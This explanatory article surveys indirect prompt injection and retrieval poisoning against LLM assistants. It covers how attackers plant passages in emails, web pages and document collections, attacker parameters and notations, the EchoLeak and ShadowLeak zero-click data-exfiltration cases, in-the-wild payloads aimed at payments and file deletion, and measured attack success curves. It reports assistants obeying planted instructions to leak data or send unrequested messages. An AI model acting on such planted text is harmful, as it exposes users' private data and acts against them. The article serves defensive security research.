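# Attackers who control part of a language model's input: how many passages, where in the context, and for how long

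## Which parts of a model's input can an outsider write?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Products built on LLMs, including ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Google's Gemini, usually give the model more than what the user typed. Their software joins material from several places into one long text, called the context window or the context, which the model uses to answer. Some of this material comes from people who neither built the product nor use it, such as a stranger who sent an email, the owner of a web page, or a seller who wrote a product description. An attacker among them controls part of the model's input and nothing else.

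An office worker might ask an email assistant when a supplier promised to deliver. The context starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, followed by the worker's question. A search of the mailbox and shared files then adds passages that look relevant, some of them written by the supplier or by anyone else who has the worker's address. If the model calls a tool, for example to open a calendar entry or a web page, the software appends the result and runs the model again, so the context grows as the assistant works. Many assistants also carry over notes they saved in earlier sessions, which may paraphrase something an outsider wrote.

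Vendors want some parts of the input to have more authority over the model than others. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) condensed several vendors' documents into a ranking of these parts by authority.

| Part of the context | Who writes it | Can an outsider write in it? | Authority, after Damianakis and Psounis |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Provider or developer | Not normally | Full or high |
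| User message | The user | Only through text the user pastes in | Medium; none for quoted text |
| Retrieved passages | Whoever wrote the email, document or page | Yes | None |
| Tool results | Whoever wrote what the tool returns | Often | None |
| Recalled memories | The assistant, from earlier sessions | Indirectly | None, if saved automatically |

The ranking is a summary that no vendor has adopted as a standard, but it shows that outsiders write almost exclusively in the parts of the input that should have no authority to give instructions. However, the model receives the whole input as one sequence of text, and Damianakis and Psounis cite controlled measurements in which widely used models did not reliably separate instructions from data.

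An outsider may need to control only a small part of the input. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests an attacker who is a seller and can write only the content attached to its own product. The seller cannot change the system prompt or the user's instructions, see the user's private information, alter the public facts about any product, or touch the assistant's tools, permissions and search. The assistant was OpenAI's GPT-5, and six models simulated the user. Compared with neutral content from the same seller, the attack raised the share of episodes in which the simulated user approved the seller's product by 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in three test environments. The assistant had the user's preferences and worked out the personal sales pitch itself, without the seller learning anything about the user. All the users were simulated, and the products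 never clashed with the user's core requirements, so the figures do not predict what people would do with real money.

### How a passage gets into the context

Search-based assistants mostly follow a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, describe it in a form that makes the attacker's opening easy to see. There is a collection of texts $T_1, \dots, T_d$, which might be Wikipedia, a company's files or a mailbox. A program called an encoder turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question $Q$ arrives, an encoder does the same for the question. The search step, or retriever, then computes a similarity score for every text,

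$$S(Q, T_i) = \mathrm{Sim}(f_Q(Q), f_T(T_i)),$$

where $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders for questions and texts and $\mathrm{Sim}$ is a standard measure of closeness such as the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The retriever keeps the $k$ texts with the highest scores, the software places them in the context next to the question, and the model writes its answer from them.

That score doesn't depend on who wrote the text. An attacker who can add to the collection competes for the $k$ places on the same terms as everyone else, and can write with a particular question in mind, which honest authors seldom do. Zou and colleagues note that an attacker could, for example, edit Wikipedia, post fake news or run a website that the collection draws on, and that an insider could add to a company's private files. They cite an estimate, which they describe as conservative, that an attacker could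 maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

Three numbers describe such an attack. N is how many passages the attacker plants in the collection for one target question, k is how many passages the retriever places in the context, and k' is how many of those k are the attacker's. If an attacker plants five passages, the retriever returns five, and other texts outscore two of the planted ones, then N is 5, k is 5 and k' is 3. The usual measure of the outcome is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials in which the attacker gets what they wanted. In one of Zou and colleagues' experiments, with N at 5, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97% of the target questions, an ASR of 97%.

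The collection in that experiment held 2,681,468 clean texts, so five planted texts are about two in a million. But the model reads only the k top-ranked passages, and the attacker's share of those can range from none to all.

### Typing a prompt and planting a text

In direct prompt injection, the attacker uses the product themselves, so they can see each answer and try again with different wording. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that a model will read while serving someone else, who is the victim. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) described the indirect case and demonstrated it on applications built for the purpose and on real systems such as Microsoft's Bing Chat. It argued that once applications feed retrieved text to a model and let it call other services, an attacker can reach users remotely without access to their accounts.

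Planting text is in most ways the weaker position. Zou and colleagues assume an attacker who can neither read the collection nor query the model, and in their stricter setting cannot query the retriever either. Such an attacker writes once and waits for somebody to ask a question that brings the text up. But the attacker gains the victim's access, because the assistant that reads the planted text may be able to open files and send messages that the attacker could not. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, notes that indirect prompt injection may work without any direct input from the user.

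The content of planted text matters as much as its position. An attacker can plant an instruction to make the model abandon its task for another one, or leave the task alone and plant false evidence for it. Zou and colleagues study the second method, called knowledge poisoning. In their example, the target question is "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and the target answer, the one the attacker wants, is Tim Cook. A model that gives this answer because a retrieved passage supports it is answering from the passages, as its developer intended.

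A model that never obeyed retrieved text would be safe from planted instructions but just as exposed to planted falsehoods, because a false statement contains no instruction to obey. Fact-checking would do little against the seller in Wang and colleagues' study, who changes no public facts and plants only instructions on how to present them. Zou and colleagues also argue that false evidence is stealthier than injected instructions, because earlier work had detected those with few misses and few false alarms.

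### Planted instructions on the public web

Instructions aimed at language models are not hard to find on live websites. Whether they do anything is another matter.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports the largest count of injections on the web. The study searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. Checking showed that 12,075 of the 27,860 matches were injections, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or roughly eight pages per million. The rest were innocent, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Searching two other services for the same kind of phrase brought the total to 15,387, but these additions can't be used to estimate how common injections are. The count is a minimum, because the method misses disguised wording,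 languages other than English and sites that show the planted text only to AI visitors.

In the Common Crawl set, site operators had put 80.6% of the injections on their own sites. Another 17.6% came from people who supply content to a platform, such as job advertisements, and only 1.8% came from comments and similar user posts. The "outsider" is therefore usually the site's own operator, who is an outsider only to the assistant and its user. Most of these authors seem to want to drive automated visitors away or make them fail. Over the whole set, 8,469 injections are meant to make the model produce garbage, 4,093 are objections to the reuse of personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 are meant to expose bots (one injection can have several aims). Another 1,521 promote a product, a source or a person, and thirteen are meant to extract secrets or system prompts.

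About 70% of the injections are in parts of a page that browsers do not display, and they can stay there a long time. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already carried an injection then. That figure covers only pages that still had one in October 2025, so it does not show how many older injections had disappeared. Following injections forward in time suggests they are less durable. By January 2026, about a third of those placed in ordinary page elements could no longer be found.

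Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether the injections work. In 5,200 runs, they gave 100 injections to 13 models, each in four formats, and asked for a summary of the page. When the models received the page as plain text, they followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs, and small models did so in 8.0%. The rate was 1.1% when the page's code was left in and 0.2% with the full raw response from the server. These two low figures somewhat understate the models' susceptibility, since about a fifth to a quarter of the runs on those longer formats ended in errors, largely because the input did not fit. Summarising is also a mild test because no model had access to an inbox or could make payments, so the results measure compliance but don't show what a compromised agent would do.

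Google and the security company Forcepoint published their own reports in April 2026. Google also searched Common Crawl, had its Gemini model sort the matches and reviewed the remainder by hand. It found pranks, helpful notes for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, attempts to keep AI agents away, and a smaller number of attempts to steal data or delete files, which it judged unsophisticated. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute number, so the increase could be a few dozen or thousands.

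Sewani's Forcepoint report, *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, documents ten injections on live sites. Two try to trigger payments, one of them for $5,000, and others try to steal an access key, delete files or divert traffic. Sewani concludes that in every case an agent reads the page and a real-world action follows, but the report identifies no agent that acted and no victim. It describes only what the texts would do if an agent obeyed them. Sewani also takes the reuse of the same wording on several domains as a sign of organised tooling. That may be right, but people copying one another would produce the same pattern. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates account for 95% of their injections, most of which site owners had placed themselves. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared the two reports and noted that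 neither team had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports two later cases seen by the security company Zscaler. A planted text has no effect unless an agent retrieves it, and in both cases the attackers first pushed their pages up the search results so that agents would be more likely to find them. One page was disguised as documentation for a programming library and instructed coding agents to buy a worthless $3 licence.

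### EchoLeak

The best-documented case against a commercial product is a working attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Microsoft's office software, which the security firm Aim Security built and privately reported in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs what the attack assumed. The attacker has no account at the target organisation and cannot query Copilot, but can email an employee. When the employee later asks Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot's search pulls the email into the context along with internal material. Without the employee clicking anything, the instructions planted in the email cause Copilot's reply to leak some of that material to the attacker.

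Microsoft had a classifier to catch planted instructions, but the email got past it because it read like a normal business request. This somewhat weakens Zou and colleagues' point about stealth, because detectors that do well on known injections may not do well on one written to avoid them.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The scores differ partly because Microsoft judged that the flaw could affect systems beyond the vulnerable component, and the database did not.

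Nobody has shown that EchoLeak harmed anyone. Microsoft said that attackers had not exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed its exploitation as "none". Customers could easily miss an attack that employees can't see, so the lack of reports from them is weak evidence that no attack happened. Microsoft's statement is stronger evidence because Microsoft runs the service.

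A similar flaw, known as ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when users connected it to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one crafted email could lead the agent to search the inbox and send what it found to an outside address. The request came from the service, not the user's computer, so a company monitoring its own machines might have seen nothing. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August. There is no evidence of a campaign against real users in this case either.

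## How is partial control expressed as attacker parameters?

EchoLeak and ShadowLeak each required a single email. That is a vague measure of control because it doesn't specify how many other passages the model read with the email, whether the attacker could influence the email's position among them, or how many emails the attacker had already tried. Researchers specify these details as parameters, but they have no common notation, and the same letter can mean different things in two papers.

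### Four notations

Damianakis and Psounis write the context as

$$C = \langle s, u, d \rangle,$$

where $s$ is the system prompt, $u$ the user message and $d$ the set of data segments, which includes retrieved passages, tool results and memories. The attacker supplies a text $x$. In direct injection $x$ goes into $u$, and in indirect injection it goes into one of the segments in $d$. A fixed test decides whether the model's response achieves the attacker's objective, and the attacker looks for the $x$ most likely to pass it. The notation marks the limit of an outsider's control, since $x$ never goes into $s$. It has no term for how many segments the attacker owns or where they stand, because Damianakis and Psounis want to classify injections by their construction, whatever route they take.

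The route is the whole subject of Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, who study agents that work through files, emails, chat messages and web pages. They write an injection as

$$I = (c, \ell), \qquad \ell = (s, p),$$

where $c$ is the content and $\ell$ the placement. A placement consists of a surface $s$, such as a README file or a calendar entry, and a position $p$ at the start, middle or end of it. The attacker can change what a surface contains but cannot touch the user's instruction, the system prompt or the model's parameters. Keeping $c$ fixed while changing $\ell$ lets Guo and colleagues measure the effect of placement alone.

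They mostly report conditional ASR, which counts only the trials in which the agent actually read the planted text. Since unread text can't do anything, the ordinary rate is the product of two factors:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr(\text{read}) \times \Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{read}).$$

If an agent opens a file in one run out of twenty and always obeys the instructions in it, conditional ASR is 100% and ASR is 5%. Anyone comparing two papers needs to know which figure each one reports.

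The other two notations count passages. Zou and colleagues plant N passages for each target question, so an attack on M questions adds M × N passages to the collection. They usually set N to 5 and target ten questions in a trial, which adds fifty passages. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead count the attacker's k' passages among the k retrieved, which may contain anything and appear at any rank. In the version they mainly study, the attacker's passages push k' honest ones out of the results, so k stays the same. In the other version, the attacker rewrites k' of the retrieved passages.

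| Source | Notation | What it specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damianakis and Psounis | $x$ inside $u$ or one segment of $d$ | Which parts of the context the attacker can write in | Number of segments owned, place, persistence |
| Guo and colleagues | $(c, (s, p))$ | What the attacker planted, on which surface and where within it | How much other text the agent reads |
| Zou and colleagues | N per target question | What the attacker adds to the collection | How much of it the retriever returns |
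| Xiang and colleagues | k' of k | What the attacker owns among the retrieved passages | What it took to get there |

Damianakis and Psounis use $s$ for the system prompt, which an outsider cannot write, while Guo and colleagues use it for the surface, the part an outsider can write. Damianakis and Psounis also use $k$ for the length of the planted text in tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). Below, $k$ is always the number of retrieved passages.

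### Share of the collection and share of the context

N belongs to the collection and k' to the context, and most confusion about "a tiny amount of poisoned data" comes from swapping them. Two standard measures of search quality connect the two:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{k'}{k}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{k'}{N}.$$

Precision is the attacker's share of the retrieved passages, and recall is the share of the planted passages that the retriever returned. Five planted texts in a collection of 2.7 million make up about 0.0002% of it. But if k is 5 and the retriever returns all five, they make up 100% of the retrieved passages, and the model has no legitimate passage to compare them with.

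Zou and colleagues' main experiments came very close to this. They set both N and k to 5, so precision and recall are equal. On the collection of 2.7 million texts, both were 0.96 when the attacker knew nothing about the retriever, or 4.8 of the five places on average. They were 1.0 on a second collection of 5.2 million texts and 0.89 on a third of 8.8 million. The attacker's share of the collection fell by more than two thirds from the smallest to the largest, while their share of the retrieved passages stayed around nine tenths or higher.

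An attacker can also control many pages and still have a low k'. If someone edited 6.5% of Wikipedia, the estimate that Zou and colleagues cite, k' would most likely be zero for a question on a subject that none of the edited pages mentions.

Since k' can't exceed N or k, an attacker who plants one passage when k is 10 can control at most a tenth of the retrieved passages. Planting more than k passages can't raise k' above k, though it may make the attacker more likely to fill all k places.

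Attack and defence papers can therefore both describe "a few malicious passages" and mean very different attackers. Xiang and colleagues mostly test their defence with one malicious passage among ten (k' = 1, k = 10), a share of 10%. They argue that k' is usually small in web search, because the search engine itself is trustworthy and an attacker is unlikely to hold all the top results. They also say the problem only makes sense while useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones, since otherwise even a person couldn't work out the right answer from the passages alone. In Zou and colleagues' attack, malicious passages far outnumber honest ones. A defence that works when 10% of the passages are malicious doesn't contradict an attack that succeeds when nearly all of them are. The disagreement is over what share attackers can get in practice, which depends on the collection. Taking every top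 result for a popular web search is hard, but a narrow question to a company's file store may have only one or two honest documents competing with the attacker's.

### Nine labels

The number of passages an attacker controls does not describe their content. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) label each injection on nine dimensions, each with two possible values. They included a dimension only if the other eight could not fully express it and if changing its value changes which defences apply. The labels apply to the planted instruction together with the user's task and the system that reads it, so the same words can get different labels in different settings. For example, a sentence in a document asking the reader to send a finished report to some address is content if the user wanted a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked the assistant to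 carry out the document's instructions.

| Dimension | The two values | Mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | Untrusted or trusted, under the system's own policy | Control |
| Fragmentation | One payload, or several that each supply part of the attack | Control |
| Presentation visibility | Visible to the user, or hidden | Control |
| Instruction interpretability | A reviewer can read it directly, or must decode or translate it first | Content |
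| Conditionality | Applies always, or only if a stated condition is met | Content |
| Agent state modification | Seeks a lasting change to memory or settings, or does not | Content, with an effect on later control |
| Topic relation | On or off the topic of the user's task | Content |
| Intended effect | Changes which actions the agent takes, or only what goes into them | Content |
| Original-task completion | Leaves the user's task intact, or disrupts it | Content |

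The last column is not part of Chang and colleagues' scheme. Three of the dimensions describe what the attacker controls: whose name is on the source, how many places they can write in, and whether they can write where the user doesn't look. In one public case that Chang and colleagues label, a single file gave the attacker both a trusted source and a hidden place to write. Someone added invisible characters to a legitimate skill (a file of instructions that a user installs for an agent), which counts as a trusted source because the user had accepted it.

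Fragmentation, which describes whether an attack needs several pieces, is easy to mistake for N. Chang and colleagues use the label multi-payload for a demonstration against the coding agent Devin in which two web pages each supplied a step that the other lacked. Zou and colleagues designed each of their five passages to produce the target answer by itself, so those passages are repetition. A count of five therefore doesn't determine the fragmentation label. Strictly, the scheme's nine labels don't apply to Zou and colleagues' passages, because the scheme classifies planted instructions and knowledge poisoning contains none.

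Agent state modification involves both control and content. The request to save something is content, but if the agent complies, the attacker's text can return in later sessions, possibly with more authority than the original source had. The label records what the attacker intends, whether or not the agent complies. Chang and colleagues label intended effect and task completion the same way, so an attack's label doesn't change when a model behaves differently.

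One of their experiments shows how much the content labels can matter when the attacker's access stays the same. They ran 40 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks with simulated tools, against GPT-5.6-Luna, and none succeeded. Another model then rewrote each case so that the instruction was conditional, related to the user's topic, and aimed only at the content of an action, without changing source trust or the way the text reached the agent. Seven of the 40 rewritten cases (17.5%) succeeded. The sample was small and the rewriting could also alter the user's task and the attacker's goal, so the result can't be credited to the labels alone. Still, an attack success rate for "an attacker who controls one tool result" means little unless the content is also specified.

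Chang and colleagues also checked which pairs of labels occur together in nine existing benchmarks. Of 144 possible pairs, 19 never do. Fifteen of those 19 are among the 36 pairs of less common values, such as hidden, conditional, trusted-source and multi-payload. Chang and colleagues don't claim the nine dimensions are complete, and mention the medium of the planted material (text, image or audio) and spread between agents as possible additions.

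### What the counts leave out

Even with N, k, k' and nine labels, two attackers with identical entries may be in very different positions.

The simplest thing a passage count omits is length. An attacker who controls 10% of the passages controls 10% of the text only if those passages are, on average, as long as the rest. In a set of Amazon reviews used in *ObliInjection* (Wang, Jia and Gong, 2025), the longest review is about 34 times as long as the average. Placed among 99 average reviews, it would be 1% of the reviews but about a quarter of the words. Zou and colleagues, by contrast, asked for only about 30 words of false evidence in each planted passage.

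Attackers also vary in what they know about the retriever. Zou and colleagues test one setting in which the attacker has no access to it and a white-box setting in which the attacker has its parameters. The white-box setting is plausible because some products use retrievers that anyone can download. The extra knowledge helped only a little, raising the attacker's average share of the retrieved passages from 96% to 100% on the smallest collection and from 89% to 94% on the largest. Both settings assume the attacker knows the target question, which may be the bigger assumption, since real users phrase things as they like.

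Threat models also differ in how much the attacker knows about and controls the order of the passages. Xiang and colleagues let the attacker choose the rank of the planted passages and know everything about the system, including the user's question, because they want a guarantee that holds in the worst case. In *ObliInjection*, Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker writes one segment out of n and knows neither n nor the order. Both papers study k' = 1. Reviews and news articles may come sorted by date, which an attacker could anticipate, but retrieved passages and lists of tools often have no natural order, and a provider can shuffle segments. When the target model's parameters are public, however, Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker has them and can tune the planted text against the model beforehand.

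The number of attempts probably distorts comparisons the most. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran a public contest in which 839 people tried to make a simulated email assistant send a message that its user hadn't asked for. Participants knew which defences they faced, got feedback on every submission and faced no penalty for failures. Fewer than 1% of the roughly 371,000 submissions in the main phase reached the goal. But on Level 4, where the message also had to contain a figure from another email, 60% of the teams that tried eventually succeeded, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant and a text classifier as the defence. The first figure measures the odds that one attempt succeeds, and the second the odds that a persistent team does. They also cover different sets of trials, so the gap between them isn't exact. Abdelnabi and colleagues prefer the team figure for comparing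 difficulty, because the submission figure depends on where teams chose to spend their effort.

Successful teams needed on average 89 submissions before their first success against the text classifier, and 506 against a defence in which another language model judged each email. The numbers varied enormously, with some teams succeeding quickly and others needing thousands of tries. An attacker who plants text and never sees the result is in a much worse position than these teams, so a record should state both the number of attempts and whether the attacker gets feedback. In one of their experiments, Guo and colleagues give an attacker without feedback a budget of attempts to place the same content in different positions.

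None of the counts shows whether the attacker can edit the text later, which matters because defenders change things too. Between the two phases of the contest, the organisers strengthened their defences and blocked paraphrases of earlier attacks. The owner of a web page could respond to a change like that by rewriting the page, but the sender of an email can't edit it and would have to get another one into the mailbox. The counts also don't show how long planted text lasts. It may last for one session, for as long as the source exists, or, if the assistant has saved it to memory, even after someone has deleted the source.

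### One email among ten

Suppose an attacker outside a company sends one email to an employee whose assistant summarises the ten most recent emails on request. The attacker wants the assistant to send a message the employee didn't ask for, and to deliver the summary as usual so that nobody notices. Level 2 of Abdelnabi and colleagues' contest is almost the same situation, except that the attacker's email is always in the middle of the ten, so its inclusion and position don't depend on luck. The mailbox below holds 20,000 emails, a number chosen for illustration.

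| Parameter | Value | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Source and label | One email, untrusted | The system distrusts outside senders |
| N | 1 | |
| k | 10 | |
| k' | 1 | Only while fewer than ten newer emails have arrived |
| Share of the collection | 0.005% | 1 of 20,000 |
| Share of the retrieved passages | 10% | By count; by length it could be far more |
| Place among the ten | Somewhere in the middle | Depends on other people's emails |
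| Place within the email | Start, middle or end | The attacker chooses |
| Length | The attacker chooses | Up to any limit the assistant sets |
| Visibility | Visible, in the body | |
| Payloads | One, complete in itself | |
| Knowledge of the retriever | Complete, in effect | It takes the newest emails |
| Knowledge of the order | Partial | Probably by date, but the attacker can't see the other emails |
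| Attempts and feedback | One, none | |
| Editing later | Impossible | |
| Persistence | Until ten newer emails arrive | Nothing goes to memory |
| Content labels | Directly readable, unconditional, no change to agent state, off-topic, changes the agent's actions, leaves the task intact | |

Guo and colleagues would describe this as an injection on the surface "email". Xiang and colleagues would describe it as k' = 1 with k = 10, the setting they mostly test.

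Now suppose the attacker sends ten emails. If all ten arrive on the morning of the summary, N is 10, k' is 10 and the attacker has written everything the assistant summarises, but has only one attempt. If they arrive one a week and the employee asks for a summary each week, N is still 10 by the end, but k' is 1 each time and the attacker has had ten attempts. With a 5% success rate per attempt and independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Assuming independence overstates the attacker's chances, since a model that ignored a text once is likely to ignore it again.

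Timing alone can make the attack fail. Once ten newer emails have arrived, k' and the ASR are both zero, but the conditional ASR is unchanged.

In the contest's Level 3, the employee asks a question about a project and the assistant searches for the ten most relevant emails instead of taking the ten newest. The planted email must then be similar enough to the query to rank in the top ten, so knowing how the retriever works helps the attacker. The email also persists longer, since it can be retrieved for as long as it stays in the mailbox rather than dropping out after ten newer emails arrive.

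Reducing k from 10 to 2 raises the attacker's share to 50%, but two newer emails are then enough to push theirs out. Against GPT-4o-mini, teams in the contest solved Level 1, which had a k of 2, less often than any other level. Level 1 also put the attacker's email last instead of in the middle, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a larger share from the effect of position.

Some changes to an attack matter even though they don't alter any of the counts. If the attacker sends the same words from a colleague's hijacked account, a system that trusts internal email will label them trusted and won't apply its restrictions on untrusted text. Moving the instruction from the email body to an attachment's metadata hides it from the employee, but the attack then works only if the assistant reads metadata. If the assistant keeps notes between sessions and the email asks it to save one, the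 attacker's goal is now to change the assistant's state, and deleting the email may not end the attack. If the attacker uses a shared document instead of an email, they can revise the text after each summary and get many attempts from one delivery.

The employee can also change the record without the attacker doing anything. If the employee asks for replies to the ten emails, sending mail becomes an authorised action. An instruction that only redirects a reply to another address then changes the content of an expected action, so a defence that looks for unexpected actions does not detect it.

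## How does attack success change with the number of poisoned passages?

The assistant in the email example read one hostile email among ten. An attacker who gets more text in front of the model should do better, and several experiments measure by how much. Nearly all of them study knowledge poisoning, because a false answer to a factual question looks easy to score. Most follow the design that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, so this section starts with their results, even though the models they tested are now old.

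### One to five poisoned passages out of five

Zou and colleagues drew 100 questions from each of three public sets, Natural Questions (questions people typed into Google), HotpotQA (questions that need facts from more than one article) and MS MARCO (web search questions). For each question, GPT-4 made up a wrong answer for the attack to target, and the researchers checked by hand that it differed from the right one. The system retrieved five passages per question and gave them to PaLM 2, a 2023 Google model, with instructions to answer briefly from the passages and to say when they didn't contain the answer. With no attack, PaLM 2 correctly answered 70% of the questions from Natural Questions, 80% from HotpotQA and 83% from MS MARCO.

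A planted passage has to meet two conditions in this design. The retriever must rank it among the top k, and a model that reads it with no other passage must give the target answer. Meeting only the first condition achieved very little. Passages that matched the question closely but contained no false answer took practically all five places, but the model gave the target answer to only 3%, 6% and 2% of the questions in the three sets.

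When attackers planted five passages per question and had no access to the retriever, their success rate across eight models ranged from 88 to 97% on Natural Questions, from 93 to 99% on HotpotQA and from 89 to 96% on MS MARCO. The size of the collection made little difference. Against a chatbot built on all of English Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages, the same attack succeeded 95%, 100% and 94% of the time, respectively. It did worse against systems that check the relevance of retrieved passages before using them (73 to 87%) and against a simple agent that ran its own searches (72%, 58% and 52%, respectively).

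In all of these runs, poisoned passages filled nearly every place in the context. In an appendix to the paper, the researchers isolated the effect of k' by keeping k at 5 and raising the number of poisoned passages among those retrieved from one to five, one at a time. They chose the poisoned passages at random from the planted ones and filled the remaining places with clean passages. An attack counted as successful if the model's answer contained the target answer as a string.

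| Question set | Attacker's knowledge of the retriever | k' = 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | None | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
| Natural Questions | Full | 40% | 67% | 83% | 92% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | None | 54% | 64% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | Full | 51% | 75% | 91% | 93% | 94% |
| MS MARCO | None | 44% | 65% | 84% | 93% | 99% |
| MS MARCO | Full | 35% | 56% | 75% | 87% | 93% |

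A single poisoned passage among four clean ones produces the target string for a third to a half of the questions. Adding a second passage usually raises success the most, and later ones add less. On Natural Questions, when the attacker has no access to the retriever, the second through fifth passages add 28, 8, 6 and 10 points.

Attack success rates here are mostly lower when the attacker has full knowledge of the retriever. That knowledge helps a passage get retrieved, but the researchers had already fixed how many poisoned passages the model would read, so the rates depend only on how well the text works on the model. Zou and colleagues suspect that optimising the wording for the retriever slightly damages its meaning.

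Another of their results allows a rough check of the table under ordinary retrieval. They tested planted passages that the retriever ranked less reliably, and these took on average 2.4 of the five places on Natural Questions and 1.8 on MS MARCO (calculated from the reported precision of 0.48 and 0.36). The attacks succeeded 69% and 57% of the time. Both rates are slightly lower than the table would suggest for those counts, as expected if some questions attracted several poisoned passages and others none, because each additional passage raises the success rate by less than the one before.

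An attack can fail because a clean passage contradicts the poisoned one. When GPT-4 was asked who wrote the carol "What Child Is This?", a poisoned passage named John Newton and a clean one named William Chatterton Dix, and GPT-4 answered Dix. An attack can also fail because the poisoned passage is badly written. One such passage mentioned the correct name of a chemical ion before offering a false one, and GPT-3.5 gave the correct name. The researchers found cases like this even when every retrieved passage was poisoned.

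### More planted passages, or a longer context

Zou and colleagues also varied the number of poisoned passages (N) and the number of retrieved passages (k) one at a time. With k fixed at 5, success rose as N went from 1 to 5 and then levelled off, since at most k poisoned passages can be retrieved. Recall therefore falls once N exceeds k, while precision stays high.

With the number of poisoned passages (N) fixed at 5, attack success stayed high while the number of retrieved passages (k) was 5 or less, and declined as k grew past 5. By then recall was close to 1, meaning nearly all the poisoned passages had been retrieved, so nearly every additional passage was clean. If k is 10 and N is 5, at least five of the ten passages are clean, and the model can weigh them against the false answer.

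The largest k tested was 50, where the five planted passages make up about 10% of those retrieved. At that setting, success on HotpotQA was 41% for the attacker with no knowledge of the retriever and 43% for the one with full knowledge, down from 99% and 94% at k = 5. An attacker can counter this by planting more passages, since success at k = 50 rose again as N increased. Longer contexts also cost the operator more to process.

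Neither the number of poisoned passages nor their share of the context is enough on its own to predict attack success. On HotpotQA, attacks succeeded 54% of the time when one of five passages was poisoned and 41% of the time when five of fifty were. The second case had five times as many poisoned passages but half the share.

### Does each passage work independently?

A very simple model can describe the curve from one to five passages. Suppose each poisoned passage has the same chance p of producing the target answer, whatever the other passages contain, and one success is enough. Then m passages succeed with probability

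$$P(m) = 1 - (1 - p)^m.$$

On Natural Questions, when the attacker has no knowledge of the retriever, p is 0.48. The formula predicts success rates of 73%, 86%, 93% and 96% for two to five passages, and the observed rates were 76%, 84%, 90% and 100%. These predictions and the others below are calculated from the published rates and do not come from Zou and colleagues.

The fit extends beyond one row. The one-passage rates in the six rows above give 24 predictions, and 21 of them are within about five points of the measured rate. With 100 questions per cell, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, so five-point gaps could easily be sampling error.

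The formula's three large errors are all on HotpotQA when the attacker has no access to the retriever. One passage succeeds 54% of the time there, so the formula predicts 79%, 90%, 96% and 98% for two to five passages. The measured rates were 64%, 78%, 88% and 100%. The second passage added 10 points instead of the predicted 25.

A shortfall like this would appear if the attack worked more easily on some questions than on others. The questions that survive one poisoned passage would then be the harder ones, and a second passage would be less likely to work on them than the average suggests. In the extreme case, where the attack always works on 54% of questions and never on the rest, the curve would be flat. The formula fits the other HotpotQA row, where the attacker knows the retriever, well (75%, 91%, 93% and 94% measured, against 76%, 88%, 94% and 97% predicted), so the shortfall doesn't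 seem to come simply from HotpotQA requiring the model to combine facts. Some of the gap may be chance, and the data don't show what causes the rest.

A good fit doesn't show that the passages work independently either, because the context always has five places and each added poisoned passage replaces a clean one. The rise from 48% to 100% therefore combines the effect of repeating the false answer with the effect of removing the evidence against it.

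It is easy to write down a model with a completely different mechanism that fits about as well. Suppose the passages compete, and each poisoned one counts w times as much as a clean one. With m poisoned and c clean passages,

$$P(m, c) = \frac{wm}{wm + c}.$$

The one-passage rates imply that w is about 3.7 on Natural Questions and 4.7 on HotpotQA.

| | k' = 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
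| Natural Questions, measured | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
| Independent passages | 48% | 73% | 86% | 93% | 96% |
| Competing passages | 48% | 71% | 85% | 94% | 100% |
| HotpotQA, measured | 54% | 64% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
| Independent passages | 54% | 79% | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| Competing passages | 54% | 76% | 88% | 95% | 100% |

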